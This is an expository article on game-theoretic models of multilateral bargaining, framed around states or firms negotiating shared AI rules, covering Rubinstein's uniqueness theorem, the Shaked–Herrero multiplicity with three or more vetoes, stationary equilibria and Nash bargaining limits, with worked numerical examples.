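# Uniqueness of equilibria in multilateral bargaining over shared AI rules

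## How sequential bargaining models work and what a unique prediction means

Multilateral bargaining is negotiation among three or more parties over a single agreement that will bind all of them. Examples include treaty talks, coalition negotiations between political parties, and attempts by several states or companies to settle on common rules for artificial intelligence. The parties all prefer some agreement to none, but they disagree about which one. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has models of such talks. Some of these models have one solution, which serves as a forecast, while others have many, and something outside the model has to pick among them.

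For a long time, economists expected theory to allow many possible agreements, even between two parties. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that most economists thought the result depended on a vague "bargaining ability", and that von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, also left it to psychological traits outside their model. Economists made progress by modeling the negotiation itself as a sequence of offers and replies.

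### The parts of a model

The n parties are the people, firms or states that are bargaining, and the feasible agreements are the deals they could make. In the textbook case, they divide one unit of something valuable, so an agreement is a list of shares that add up to 1. The unit can represent the total gain from having a common rule, and a share can represent the part of that gain one party secures through the rule's details.

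The protocol sets who proposes, who answers in what order, and what happens after a refusal. Two parties usually take turns proposing. With more parties, the right to propose may rotate, pass to whoever refused the last offer, or go to a party drawn at random. In a random draw, each party's chance of making the next proposal is called its recognition probability. The survey *Legislative and Multilateral Bargaining* (Eraslan and Evdokimov, 2019) also covers protocols in which parties compete for the right to propose.

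Delay reduces the value of an agreement. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received a round later, so a higher δ means a more patient party. Binmore and colleagues note that parties who do not mind waiting, but who face a probability p that talks collapse after any refusal, reach essentially the same result with 1 − p in place of δ. A δ of 0.9 can therefore describe a one-in-ten risk of breakdown after each refusal. The disagreement payoff is what a party gets if no agreement is ever reached, and in the textbook case it is zero.

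These parts determine each party's continuation value, which is the payoff it expects, discounted to today, if the current proposal fails. A party accepts an offer worth more than this value and refuses one worth less.

### Whose consent a proposal needs

The last part is the consent rule. Under the unanimity rule, a proposal needs everyone's consent, so each party has a veto right, the power to stop any proposal by refusing it. Under majority rule with quota q, the consent of any q of the n parties is enough. If q is smaller than n, no party has a veto, because the others can reach the quota without it.

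Other rules give only some parties a veto. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) defines a veto holder as a party who belongs to every winning coalition, meaning every group large enough or important enough to act. With three parties, A, B and C, the only winning coalition under unanimity is all three together, while under a quota of two any pair wins. If A has a veto but needs one partner, A can win with either B or C, but B and C cannot win without A.

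Under unanimity, a proposer must offer every other party at least its continuation value. Under a quota of q, it needs to do so only for the q − 1 parties with the lowest continuation values. If A alone has a veto, B and C must each offer A its continuation value when they propose, while A can choose whichever of them has the lower continuation value. Requiring even one vote fewer than unanimity can make a large difference. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that, in the division problems it covers, a party that controls the agenda obtains its favourite outcome under any quota below n, given enough rounds. Three rounds are enough when the quota is no more than two-thirds.

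### Why Nash equilibrium allows every division

A strategy is a plan for what a party will propose and accept in every situation that could arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose two parties with δ = 0.9 are dividing one unit. Party 1 always proposes 0.3 for itself and 0.7 for party 2, and rejects anything that gives it less than 0.3. Party 2 always proposes the same division and rejects anything that gives it less than 0.7. If party 1 asks for more, party 2 refuses, and party 1 gets 0.3 a round later at best. If party 2 refuses the 0.7, it waits a round for the same 0.7. Neither party gains by changing its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works for any division, so every division is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Agreement can also be delayed. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994),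 in *A Course in Game Theory*, construct equilibria in which both parties demand everything until some arbitrary round and then settle on any division.

The problem is party 2's threat. If party 1 departs from the plan and offers 0.65, party 2 plans to refuse, propose its usual division, and get 0.7 one round later. That is worth 0.63 today, so party 2 would do better to accept. The threat to refuse 0.65 works only because party 1 never makes that offer.

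Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It requires the strategies to be best replies after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Party 2 must then accept 0.65, so party 1 has no reason to offer 0.7, and the division 0.3 to 0.7 is not a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome.

Starting with talks that have a fixed last round, as Osborne (2018) does in the lecture notes *ECO2030*, helps show which division survives. With one round, the other party gets nothing by refusing, so the proposer takes everything. With two rounds, party 2 proposes last and could take everything then, which is worth 0.9 to it today, so party 1 must offer 0.9 and keeps 0.1. By the same reasoning, party 1's share is 0.91 with three rounds, 0.181 with four, 0.837 with five and 0.247 with six. The share swings depending on who proposes last,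 and the swings shrink as the talks get longer. By fifty rounds the share is within 0.003 of 0.526.

### Rubinstein's theorem and its short proof

Most negotiations have no round that everyone knows to be the last. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, took the case in which two parties alternate offers without limit, and proved that if each has a constant discount factor, exactly one division is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. The party that proposes first gets

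(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂),

and the other party accepts at once.

Rubinstein's own proof is hard to follow because, as Rasmusen (2001) notes, it covers a general class of bargaining costs. The shorter argument below comes from Shaked and Sutton (1984), *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, which studies a firm bargaining with its workers.

The argument relies on the fact that whenever a party is about to propose, the rest of the game is identical to a new game in which that party proposes first. Let M₁ be the highest payoff, and m₁ the lowest, that party 1 gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium of a game in which it proposes first. (Strictly, these are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound, since a highest or lowest payoff might not exist.) Let M₂ and m₂ be the same for party 2 when it proposes first.

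Consider what party 1 can secure. If party 2 refuses an offer, it becomes the proposer a round later and gets at most M₂, worth δ₂M₂ today. Party 2 therefore accepts anything above δ₂M₂, and party 1 can keep the remainder:

m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂M₂.

Next, how well can party 2 do when it proposes? Party 1 can always refuse, propose in the following round and get at least m₁, worth δ₁m₁ today. The two payoffs never add up to more than 1, so

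M₂ ≤ 1 − δ₁m₁.

Substituting the limit on M₂ into the inequality for m₁ gives m₁ ≥ 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁m₁), which rearranges to

m₁ ≥ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Exchanging the roles of the parties gives m₂ ≥ 1 − δ₁M₁ and M₁ ≤ 1 − δ₂m₂, which together yield M₁ ≤ (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). Party 1's lowest equilibrium payoff is thus at least this number and its highest is at most this number, so the two are equal and party 1 has only one equilibrium payoff.

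The remaining question is whether an equilibrium exists. Let x be the formula's value. Suppose party 1 always asks for x and accepts δ₁x or more, while party 2 always offers party 1 exactly δ₁x and accepts 1 − x or more. Osborne checks this pair of strategies by looking at one departure at a time. If party 1 offers party 2 more than 1 − x, it gets less than x. If it offers less, party 2 refuses and proposes δ₁x for party 1 in the next round, which is worth δ₁²x today, also less than x. The same check works for party 2.

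When both parties are equally patient, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + δ). For δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the other party gets 0.474. If the other party refuses, it becomes the proposer in the next round and gets 0.526, which is worth 0.9 × 0.526 ≈ 0.474 now, so it gains nothing by refusing.

Unequal patience can matter more than going first. If party 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and party 2 has one of 0.8, party 1 gets 0.714 when it opens. If the discount factors are swapped, party 1 is the less patient one and gets only 0.357, even though it still opens.

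### How two-party uniqueness can fail

The theorem depends on its assumptions, including some that look harmless. In one variant, delay costs each party a fixed amount per round instead of a fraction of its share. Rubinstein showed that party 1 then gets everything if its cost is lower than party 2's, and only an amount equal to party 2's cost if its cost is higher. When the two costs are equal, the equilibrium is no longer unique, because the two conditions that determined the division (each party is indifferent between accepting now and proposing next) become the same condition, and a range of divisions satisfies it. If the common cost is small, some of these equilibria also involve refused offers and delay.

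Or suppose the parties divide a dollar in whole cents. Binmore and colleagues point out that with a common δ above 0.99, every division is again a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. A proposer who wants to reduce the other party's share must cut it by at least a cent, while waiting a round costs the other party less than a cent, so the threat to refuse is now credible. They judge that in most applications the steps in which people divide are finer than the steps in which their patience differs, and that the theorem then holds. That seems right for money, but less obviously so for a rule that comes in a few distinct versions.

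Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found another kind of multiplicity. In their model, the parties' payoffs during each round of disagreement depend on how they act towards each other in that round, so the model can have several subgame perfect equilibria even with two parties.

### Stationary equilibrium

In the two-party theorem, each party has one fixed offer and one fixed acceptance threshold, whatever happened earlier. This simplicity is proved rather than assumed. With three or more parties with vetoes, subgame perfection alone no longer gives a unique prediction, so many authors assume the simplicity from the start.

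*Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) defines a strategy as stationary if a party does the same thing whenever it faces the same situation, regardless of history and date. A stationary equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every party uses a stationary strategy. This requirement reduces the set of candidate equilibria, but it must still be true that no party can gain by switching to any other strategy, stationary or not.

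Binmore and colleagues object to the stationarity restriction in the two-party model, where the theorem makes it unnecessary, because it fixes what the parties believe as well as keeping their behaviour simple. Suppose party 1 offers an even split in equilibrium but has demanded 60:40 every time so far. Under stationarity, party 2 must still expect the even split in the next round. Whether that expectation is plausible depends on the parties, and so does the credibility of any uniqueness result that holds only for stationary equilibria.

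### Four different claims of uniqueness

"The outcome is unique" can mean that all equilibria end in the same agreement, that they give each party the same expected payoff, that they consist of the same strategies, or that the predicted division approaches a single limit as the parties become very patient. All four hold in Rubinstein's model with a constant, common discount factor δ, which is probably why people treat them as the same, but in other models some can hold without the others.

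Unique strategies are the most demanding kind of uniqueness. In the general version of the theorem that Osborne and Rubinstein prove, where some feasible agreements may be wasteful, the equilibrium is only "essentially unique". If a wasteful proposal leaves a party exactly at its threshold, the party can either accept or refuse it in equilibrium. Nobody makes such a proposal, so the agreement is the same either way.

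Equilibrium payoffs can be unique even when agreements are not. For example, three equally patient parties with equal recognition probabilities might need two votes to divide a unit. Each proposer needs the vote of one of the other two, and both would accept the same share. The proposers could toss a coin, or they could follow a fixed circle in which A always picks B, B picks C and C picks A. These equilibria differ in who joins the deal, but each party's expected payoff before the talks start is the same in both. Most of the results for more than two parties establish this kind of uniqueness, called payoff uniqueness. But Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, constructs three-party examples in which even stationary equilibria differ in their payoffs, because the size of the gain depends on who joins the coalition.

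As δ approaches 1, the first proposer's share, 1/(1 + δ), tends to one half, and the advantage of going first disappears. When the parties are not equally patient, the limit depends on how fast each discount factor approaches 1 relative to the other. Binmore and colleagues fix these relative speeds by shortening the rounds while holding the parties' attitudes to time constant. Party 1's share then tends to ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two parties' discount rates per unit of time. If the discount factors per unit of time are 0.9 for party 1 and 0.8 for party 2, this limit is about 0.68. With rounds one unit long, party 1 gets 0.714 when it proposes first and 0.643 when party 2 does.

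### What hangs on uniqueness

Unique payoffs are useful in practice because they allow clear comparisons. Evdokimov notes that when each party has only one equilibrium payoff, the effect of changing a parameter is unambiguous, and no extra rule is needed for choosing among equilibria. If a party gets 0.4 under one voting rule and 0.5 under another, it does better under the second. But if the first rule allows any payoff from 0.2 to 0.6 and the second any payoff from 0.3 to 0.5, a modeller cannot rank the rules for that party without a reason to expect one equilibrium over the others. Uniqueness also lets a modeller attach a definite value to the talks and so include them in a larger problem, such as one in which parties first spend resources to improve their chance of proposing.

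Parties can still reach agreement in a model that has no unique equilibrium. In the three-party example that Binmore and colleagues take from Avner Shaked, every division of the unit is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome once δ is at least one half, and in each of the equilibria they describe, the parties agree in the first round. The model does not determine which division they choose. Uniqueness does not rule out delay either. Evdokimov notes that a bargaining model can have a unique equilibrium payoff for every party and still involve delay.

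## With three or more vetoes, any division can be an equilibrium

With two bargainers, only one division is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but adding a third party with a veto can remove this uniqueness. In Shaked's three-party example, if the parties share a discount factor δ of at least one half, any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives a single party everything. Polanski and Lazarova's *Dynamic Multilateral Markets* credits Shaked with noticing this first and Sutton's *Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (1986) with reporting it. Ray presents a version for any number of parties, which he attributes to Shaked and Herrero. Evdokimov notes a similar result under majority rule.

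### Rewarding the party that refuses

The equilibrium relies on a "current division" that all the parties know. At the start, this is whatever division they have come to expect, such as equal shares. They then follow three rules:

1. Whoever proposes, proposes the current division, and everyone accepts it.
2. If a proposer asks for more than its share of the current division, a responder whose offer is below 1/(n − 1) refuses. The current division immediately becomes "everything for this refuser".
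3. If someone refuses a proposal that matches the current division, the current division stays the same and the next proposer repeats it.

Some party can always carry out rule 2. A proposer who asks for a positive share leaves less than one unit for the n − 1 others, so at least one of them is offered less than 1/(n − 1). If several are, the parties can use any fixed order to settle who refuses.

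Suppose there are three parties, A, B and C, with δ = 0.9 and equal shares as the current division. A proposes first, asks for 0.5, and offers 0.25 to each of the others. Under rule 2, B refuses, because everyone now expects B to receive the whole unit in the next round, which is worth 0.9 to B today, much more than 0.25. A ends up with nothing, when it could have had a third.

This only works if A and C let B have everything. Suppose B asks for the whole unit and C refuses. Under rule 3, the next proposer again gives everything to B, so C still gets nothing. If C becomes the proposer and asks for something for itself, another party refuses and takes everything. C therefore cannot gain by refusing, though it does not lose either.

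B's threat is credible, unlike party 2's in the two-party example, because the other parties will reward B for carrying it out. Every proposer would then give B the whole unit, so it doesn't matter whether the parties take turns proposing, as in Shaked's version, or the refuser proposes next, as in Ray's.

### How patient the parties must be

A cannot secure a deal just by offering B the 0.9 that B would need to accept, because A also needs C's consent, and C can refuse a small offer and collect the reward instead. To be safe, A would have to offer 0.9 to each of them, or 1.8 in total, but there is only one unit to divide.

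With n parties, a proposer who wants to depart from the current division must offer δ to each of the n − 1 others. It cannot afford this if (n − 1)δ > 1, which gives the condition

δ > 1/(n − 1).

In Shaked's version the construction also works when δ equals 1/(n − 1), because the parties punish a proposer only for asking for more than its share. In Ray's version they also punish a proposer who keeps nothing and gives each of the others 1/(n − 1), so δ must be greater than 1/(n − 1).

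The threshold is 0.5 for three parties, 0.25 for five and about 0.11 for ten, so it is easier to meet with more vetoes. If δ is the chance that talks survive a refusal, ten parties could sustain any division even if each refusal had an 85% chance of ending the talks for good.

Below the threshold, some divisions cannot be equilibria. If three parties have δ = 0.4, a party that refuses an offer can expect at most the whole unit a round later, which is worth 0.4 today. The proposer can therefore offer each of the others slightly more than 0.4 and keep almost 0.2, so no equilibrium gives the first proposer less than 0.2.

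For two parties the formula gives a threshold of 1, and every discount factor is below 1. The proposer has to satisfy only one responder, so with δ = 0.9 the proposer can offer 0.9 and keep 0.1 even if the responder expects the whole unit in the next round. Since the proposer can always keep something, the responder can't expect the whole unit. This lowers what the responder can get by refusing, which raises what the proposer can keep, and so on until only one division remains.

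Shaked and Sutton's proof breaks down for the same reason. With one responder, a proposer gets at least 1 − δM, where M is the most the responder could get by proposing next. When the proposer must satisfy two equally patient responders, this lower limit becomes 1 − 2δM. If M is 1 and δ is 0.9, the limit is −0.8. Since nobody gets less than zero, the proof cannot use this limit to narrow the range of possible payoffs.

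### Lopsided divisions

The construction also works when the shares are unequal. Suppose the current division gives A 0.05, B 0.15 and C 0.80, and A proposes first. If A proposed equal shares instead, both A and B would gain if everyone accepted. But B would be offered only one third, which is below one half, so B would refuse and expect to get 0.9. A would then get nothing instead of 0.05, so A does best by proposing the current division.

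B accepts its 0.15 in the lopsided division because, if it refuses, the next proposer offers the same 0.15 a round later, which is worth only 0.135 today. The same reasoning applies to a division that gives A and B nothing, except that they then lose nothing by refusing.

It also no longer matters who proposes first. In Rubinstein's model the first proposer has an advantage, but here the current division can favour any party, including the last to reply.

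### Delay

The same threats can make the parties wait. Ray remarks that the punishments are strong enough to support wasteful outcomes and leaves the details as an exercise. For example, the parties could expect ten rounds of failure, in which each proposer asks for the whole unit and the others refuse, followed by equal shares in the eleventh round. With δ = 0.9, each party's third is worth only about 0.116 at the start.

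All three would be better off with equal shares in the first round, but A cannot get that division by proposing it because the parties treat any early departure from the expected pattern as a deviation. The proposal would give B one third, which is less than one half, so B would refuse and collect the whole unit in the next round. A would then get nothing, so A prefers to wait.

Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017) prove in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games* that, in a subgame perfect equilibrium, sufficiently patient parties can agree immediately on any feasible proposal or never agree. Their result covers a general class of bargaining games and allows the parties to have different discount factors.

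### When the parties vote at the same time

So far the responders have replied one after another. If they vote simultaneously, talks can fail in another way that doesn't require rewards.

Suppose A proposes equal shares and B expects C to refuse. B's vote then makes no difference, so refusing is a best reply for B. The same is true for C if it expects B to refuse. Both refusing is therefore an equilibrium of the simultaneous vote, even if both would prefer the proposal to anything they could get later. This can't happen when they reply in sequence, because if B has accepted, C knows that its own reply decides whether the proposal passes.

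These votes can sustain any division at any level of patience. The parties refuse everything except the current division, so a proposer who suggests something else gets its share of the current division a round later. This works even at δ = 0.1, whereas the reward construction needs δ of at least 0.5. Hans Haller studied such replies in *Non-cooperative bargaining of N ≥ 3 players* (1986).

Many authors regard these refusals as an artefact of the voting procedure and rule them out by excluding weakly dominated votes. A vote is weakly dominated if voting the other way is never worse for the party and is sometimes better. Suppose B is offered 0.33 and its continuation value is 0.30. B's vote has no effect if C refuses, but B gains by accepting if C accepts, so refusing is weakly dominated. Evdokimov imposes this restriction, so each voter compares its offer with its continuation value as if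 its vote were decisive.

The restriction seems mild when a party loses nothing by voting yes. But some parties, such as a government that has to defend an unpopular concession at home, are worse off for having supported a proposal that fails. If such a party expects another to refuse, it has a reason to refuse too, so its refusal is no longer weakly dominated.

Excluding weakly dominated votes doesn't remove the Shaked and Herrero equilibria either. B's continuation value after refusing 0.25 is 0.9, so refusing is the better vote whenever B's vote matters. Evdokimov gets a unique prediction by also assuming that strategies are stationary.

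### A known last round

A last round that everyone knows about does eliminate the rewards. For the simplest case, with only one round, Rubinstein (2004), in *Problem Set 9 (Extensive Games III)*, asks students to show that when one party proposes, two others reply in turn, and all three must consent, the proposer gets the whole unit. As with two parties, a responder gains nothing by refusing, so in equilibrium both responders accept zero.

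The backward calculation for longer talks also carries over from the two-party case. Suppose A, B and C take turns proposing and δ = 0.9. If there are two rounds, B proposes last and would take the whole unit, which is worth 0.9 to B in the first round. C would get nothing in the last round, so C accepts zero. A therefore offers B 0.9 and keeps 0.1. Repeating the calculation for longer talks gives these shares:

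| Number of rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.829 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.173 | 0.746 | 0.081 |

In each case there is only one equilibrium outcome. The parties can't promise B a reward for refusing, because whoever proposes last takes everything, whatever happened before. The division in the second-to-last round then doesn't depend on history either, and the same holds for every earlier round. Without a last round, the parties can always reward B in a later round.

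The prediction is extreme because it depends heavily on who proposes last. In the table, the last proposer gets at least 74% of the unit. With three rounds and δ = 0.99, C gets 98%. The advantage fades when the talks are long enough for delay to matter. With fifty rounds and δ = 0.9, A's share is about 0.367, and as the number of rounds grows, the shares of A, B and C approach 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. The parties get the same shares in the endless game if they ignore history.

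The result also needs a deadline that the parties are sure about. If they think they might extend the talks, the last proposer can no longer count on the others accepting nothing, and the backward calculation has no certain last round to start from. *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) keeps a fixed deadline but lets the parties make offers at random times, so nobody knows who will have the last chance to propose. All equilibria where behaviour depends only on the current situation then give the same expected payoffs.

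### Whether the threats are believable

Giving B the whole unit for one refusal seems to be the least plausible part of the construction, but a smaller reward would do. With three parties and δ = 0.9, suppose the next division gives the refuser 0.6, the bystander 0.4 and the proposer who deviated nothing. The refuser's 0.6 is worth 0.54 today, which is more than any offer below one half, so the refuser still prefers to refuse. These smaller rewards also sustain every division. With ten parties and the same δ, the refuser needs only about 0.124, and the reward needed shrinks as the number of vetoes grows.

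The offending proposer still gets nothing, and it is harder to believe that a party with a veto would accept this. It accepts only because it expects every later proposal to leave it with nothing too. Since it would lose nothing by refusing, it would refuse if it disliked being shut out even slightly.

Suppose nobody ever gets less than 0.3. After a deviation, the party that refuses gets 0.4 and the other two, including the deviating proposer, get 0.3 each. A proposer who asks for more than 0.3 leaves less than 0.7 for the others, so at least one of them is offered less than 0.35. That party refuses, because 0.4 in the next round is worth 0.36 today. The deviating proposer then gets 0.3 a round later, worth 0.27 today, so it would have done better by keeping to the current division. These mild threats sustain every division that gives each party at least 0.3. This range is much narrower than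 before, but it still contains more than one division.

The equilibria with delay are less robust. When B collects its reward, no other division would make all three parties better off, so they have no common reason to abandon the plan. But during a ten-round delay, all three would gain by agreeing immediately. They wait only because each expects the others to punish the first party that tries to settle early. If they could discuss this openly, they would have good reason to drop that expectation together.

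The parties also need to keep track of what has happened. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, points out that Shaked's strategies have only n + 1 states, one for the original division and one for rewarding each party, but that a party may need to remember the entire history to know which state it is in. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, present the three-party case in terms of such states.

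For example, suppose B asked for the whole unit in the last round and C refused. If A had made B a low offer earlier, B was claiming its reward, and the next proposer should give B everything. If nobody had, B was trying to take more than its share, and the next proposer should reward the party that refused. A party that remembers only the last round can't tell these cases apart. The parties must also agree on the original division, or they would disagree about which proposals count as deviations.

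Limited memory alone does not restore a unique prediction, though, because Herings and colleagues use strategies that depend only on the current round and the one before it.

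## When behaviour ignores history, full veto rights give one division

The reward for refusing works only if the parties remember who refused. If every party treats every round the same, whatever happened before, B cannot expect to receive the whole unit after turning down a low offer, and only one equilibrium division remains. Okbay traces this result to Herrero, who proved it in 1985.

### From thresholds to shares

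In a stationary equilibrium, a party always makes the same proposal and accepts any offer that meets a fixed minimum, its threshold. Under the unanimity rule, the proposer must meet everyone else's threshold, so it offers each party exactly that much and keeps the remainder. The thresholds therefore determine the division.

Ray does this for equally patient parties under two protocols. In one, the first party to refuse makes the next proposal. If everyone's threshold is m, a party that refuses will keep 1 − (n − 1)m in the next round, and its threshold is what that is worth today:

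m = δ(1 − (n − 1)m), which gives m = δ/(1 + (n − 1)δ).

The proposer keeps 1/(1 + (n − 1)δ). With two parties, these are Rubinstein's shares.

The thresholds have to be equal. Party i's threshold satisfies mᵢ = δ(1 − T + mᵢ), where T is the sum of all the thresholds. Solving for mᵢ gives mᵢ = δ(1 − T)/(1 − δ), which is the same for every party.

Under Ray's other protocol, a random draw with equal chances picks each proposer. A party that refuses then has a 1/n chance of proposing and an (n − 1)/n chance of responding again:

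m = δ[(1/n)(1 − (n − 1)m) + ((n − 1)/n)m].

The terms in m inside the brackets cancel, leaving m = δ/n. Before the draw, all parties are in the same position, so each expects 1/n, and waiting a round reduces that to δ/n.

The table compares these shares for three parties with those from a fixed order of proposers.

| Who proposes after a refusal | Proposer, δ = 0.9 | Responders, δ = 0.9 | Proposer, δ = 0.99 | Responders, δ = 0.99 |
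|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first refuser | 0.357 | 0.321 each | 0.336 | 0.332 each |
| A party drawn at random | 0.400 | 0.300 each | 0.340 | 0.330 each |
| The next in a fixed order | 0.369 | 0.332 and 0.299 | 0.337 | 0.333 and 0.330 |

Responders do better when the refuser proposes next than when the next proposer is drawn at random, because refusing guarantees them the next proposal. The difference grows with the number of parties. With ten parties and δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.19 and everyone else 0.09 under a random draw, compared with 0.110 and 0.099 when the refuser proposes next.

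The lower thresholds also make it possible for A to reach a deal. Under Shaked's strategies, A would have had to offer B and C 0.9 each. With history ignored and proposers drawn at random, A needs to offer them only 0.3 each. The parties agree in the first round because their thresholds, including the proposer's own, add up to less than the unit, so the proposer gains by settling at once.

### Patience and the right to propose

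Parties usually differ in how long they can wait and in how often they get to propose. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Regularity of Pure Strategy Equilibrium Points in a Class of Bargaining Games*, sets up the equations for this case. Let party i have discount factor δᵢ, recognition probability pᵢ and threshold vᵢ, and let S be what is left of the unit after subtracting everyone's threshold. A proposer pays the others their thresholds and keeps vᵢ + S, so S is the bonus for proposing. A party that refuses therefore expects vᵢ in the next round, plus the bonus with probability pᵢ:

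vᵢ = δᵢ(vᵢ + pᵢS), which gives vᵢ = δᵢpᵢS/(1 − δᵢ).

Since the thresholds and S add up to 1,

S = 1/(1 + Σ δⱼpⱼ/(1 − δⱼ)).

There is exactly one solution. For example, take three parties that are equally likely to propose, with discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The terms δⱼpⱼ/(1 − δⱼ) are 6.33, 3 and 3, so S = 1/13.33 = 0.075. The thresholds are

v = (0.475, 0.225, 0.225).

Party 1 gets 0.55 when it proposes and 0.475 when it responds, while each of the others gets 0.3 when proposing and 0.225 when responding. Before the proposer is drawn, party 1 expects 0.5 and the others expect 0.25 each.

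The discount factors look similar, yet party 1 expects twice as much as either of the others. What matters is how much a round of waiting costs. Party 1 loses 5% of its payoff in each round and the others lose 10%. In general, a party's expected payoff is proportional to

pᵢ/(1 − δᵢ),

its chance of proposing divided by the fraction it loses per round. Halving the cost of delay is therefore worth as much as doubling the chance of proposing. To bring the three parties back to equal payoffs, party 1 would have to propose in only a fifth of the rounds and the others in two fifths each.

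A party's expected share can also fall when another party becomes more patient. If all three discount factors were 0.9, each party would expect one third. When party 1's rises to 0.95 and the others stay at 0.9, parties 2 and 3 expect a quarter each.

If a party has a veto but never proposes, pᵢ is zero and so is its threshold. It accepts a share of zero because blocking a deal never gets it a better offer. Kalandrakis notes that the equilibrium stays unique if exactly one party has a discount factor of 1, as long as that party sometimes proposes. That party then gets the whole unit, however rarely it proposes.

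*Bargaining with many players* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2008) proves uniqueness for the protocol in which the first refuser proposes next. It assumes that a party loses more from a round's delay when its share is larger, but not that discount factors are constant. Let d be the extra share a party gets by proposing. The smallest share a responder will accept, its threshold, equals today's value of getting that share plus d in the next round, so a higher d raises every threshold. All the parties' thresholds plus d must add up to the whole surplus. This total is zero when d is zero and rises steadily with d, so it equals the surplus at only one value of d.

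With the discount factors from the example, d is 0.026 and the thresholds are 0.5, 0.237 and 0.237. The more patient party still gets about twice as much as each of the others.

### When delay becomes harmless

As δ approaches 1, the shares in the table approach equal division. For a wider class of problems, the limit is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. This solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. The weighted version first raises each gain to the power of that party's weight.

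Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, study bargaining in which every party must consent and each refusal carries the same risk of breakdown. The chance that a party proposes next may depend on who proposed last. As the risk of breakdown goes to zero, the proposals in any sequence of stationary equilibria converge to the weighted Nash solution. Each party's weight is the fraction of rounds in which it would propose if the talks went on forever.

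The reason is easiest to see when the recognition probabilities are fixed. If party i's threshold is rᵢ, the extra payoff it gets by proposing is

(1 − δ)rᵢ/(δpᵢ).

Proposals by party 1 and party 2 both give every other party its threshold. If party 2's proposal replaces party 1's, party 1 loses its bonus and party 2 gains its own, in the ratio r₁/p₁ to r₂/p₂. When δ is close to 1, the two proposals are so close together that this ratio is the rate at which the parties can exchange payoffs at the agreement. A small gain for party i raises the logarithm of the weighted product by pᵢ/rᵢ per unit, so party 1's loss and party 2's gain cancel exactly. Since no such exchange raises the product, it is at its maximum.

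If the parties divide a fixed unit and care only about the size of their shares, the weighted solution gives each party a share equal to its weight. With recognition probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares approach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fixed rotation gives everyone the same weight, so it leads to equal shares whatever the order.

Suppose instead that after party 1 proposes, it proposes again with probability one half, and parties 2 and 3 are each next with probability one quarter. After party 2 or 3 proposes, all three are equally likely to be next. In the long run, party 1 proposes in 40% of rounds and the others in 30% each. Their limiting shares equal these percentages, whoever opens the talks.

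Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Suppose three parties have equal weights, and party 1's payoff is the square root of its share while the others' payoffs equal their shares. The product of the payoffs is then largest when party 1 gets 0.2 and the others get 0.4 each. Party 1 settles for less because it has more to fear from a breakdown, relative to what it would gain by holding out.

Britz and colleagues use a common risk of breakdown, so their weights do not reflect differences in patience. The formula for unequal discount factors accounts for these differences when the parties care only about the size of their shares. As rounds become shorter, party i's share becomes proportional to pᵢ/ρᵢ, where ρᵢ is its discount rate per unit of time. If 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 are discount factors per unit of time, the limiting shares in the three-party example are 0.507, 0.247 and 0.247. For two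 parties with equal chances of proposing, the limiting shares are the same as in Rubinstein's model.

The convergence result allows for many stationary equilibria while there is still a risk of breakdown. Some of these differ only in replies that don't change the outcome. If four parties each have a threshold of 1 and one of them proposes payoffs of 2, 2, 0 and 0, the last party to reply must refuse, so the earlier ones can answer either way. Other differences may affect payoffs, and these disappear only as the risk of breakdown goes to zero. Convergence also requires that the parties can trade off payoffs smoothly. Britz and colleagues point to earlier work showing that, with three or more parties, it can fail if the frontier of possible agreements has a kink.

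### A surplus that changes over time

The gain from an agreement may grow or shrink while the parties talk. Merlo and Wilson (1995), in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, let the size of the surplus and the order of moves follow a Markov process, where the probabilities for the next round depend only on the current state. A stationary strategy can then depend on this state but not on past offers. If the parties have a common discount factor and value each unit of surplus equally, each has only one stationary equilibrium payoff, though they may wait before they agree.

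Consider three parties with δ = 0.9 and equal chances of proposing. In each round the surplus is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and everyone sees it before the proposal. Let W be the sum of the parties' thresholds. They can agree only if the surplus is at least W, because otherwise the proposer cannot satisfy everyone and still do as well as by waiting. If they settle only when the surplus is 2, then

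W = 0.9(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × W),

so W is about 1.64 and each party's threshold is 0.545. In a round with a surplus of 1, the proposer would have to give the other two 1.09, which is more than there is, so the parties wait. When the surplus is 2, the proposer pays them 1.09 and keeps 0.91.

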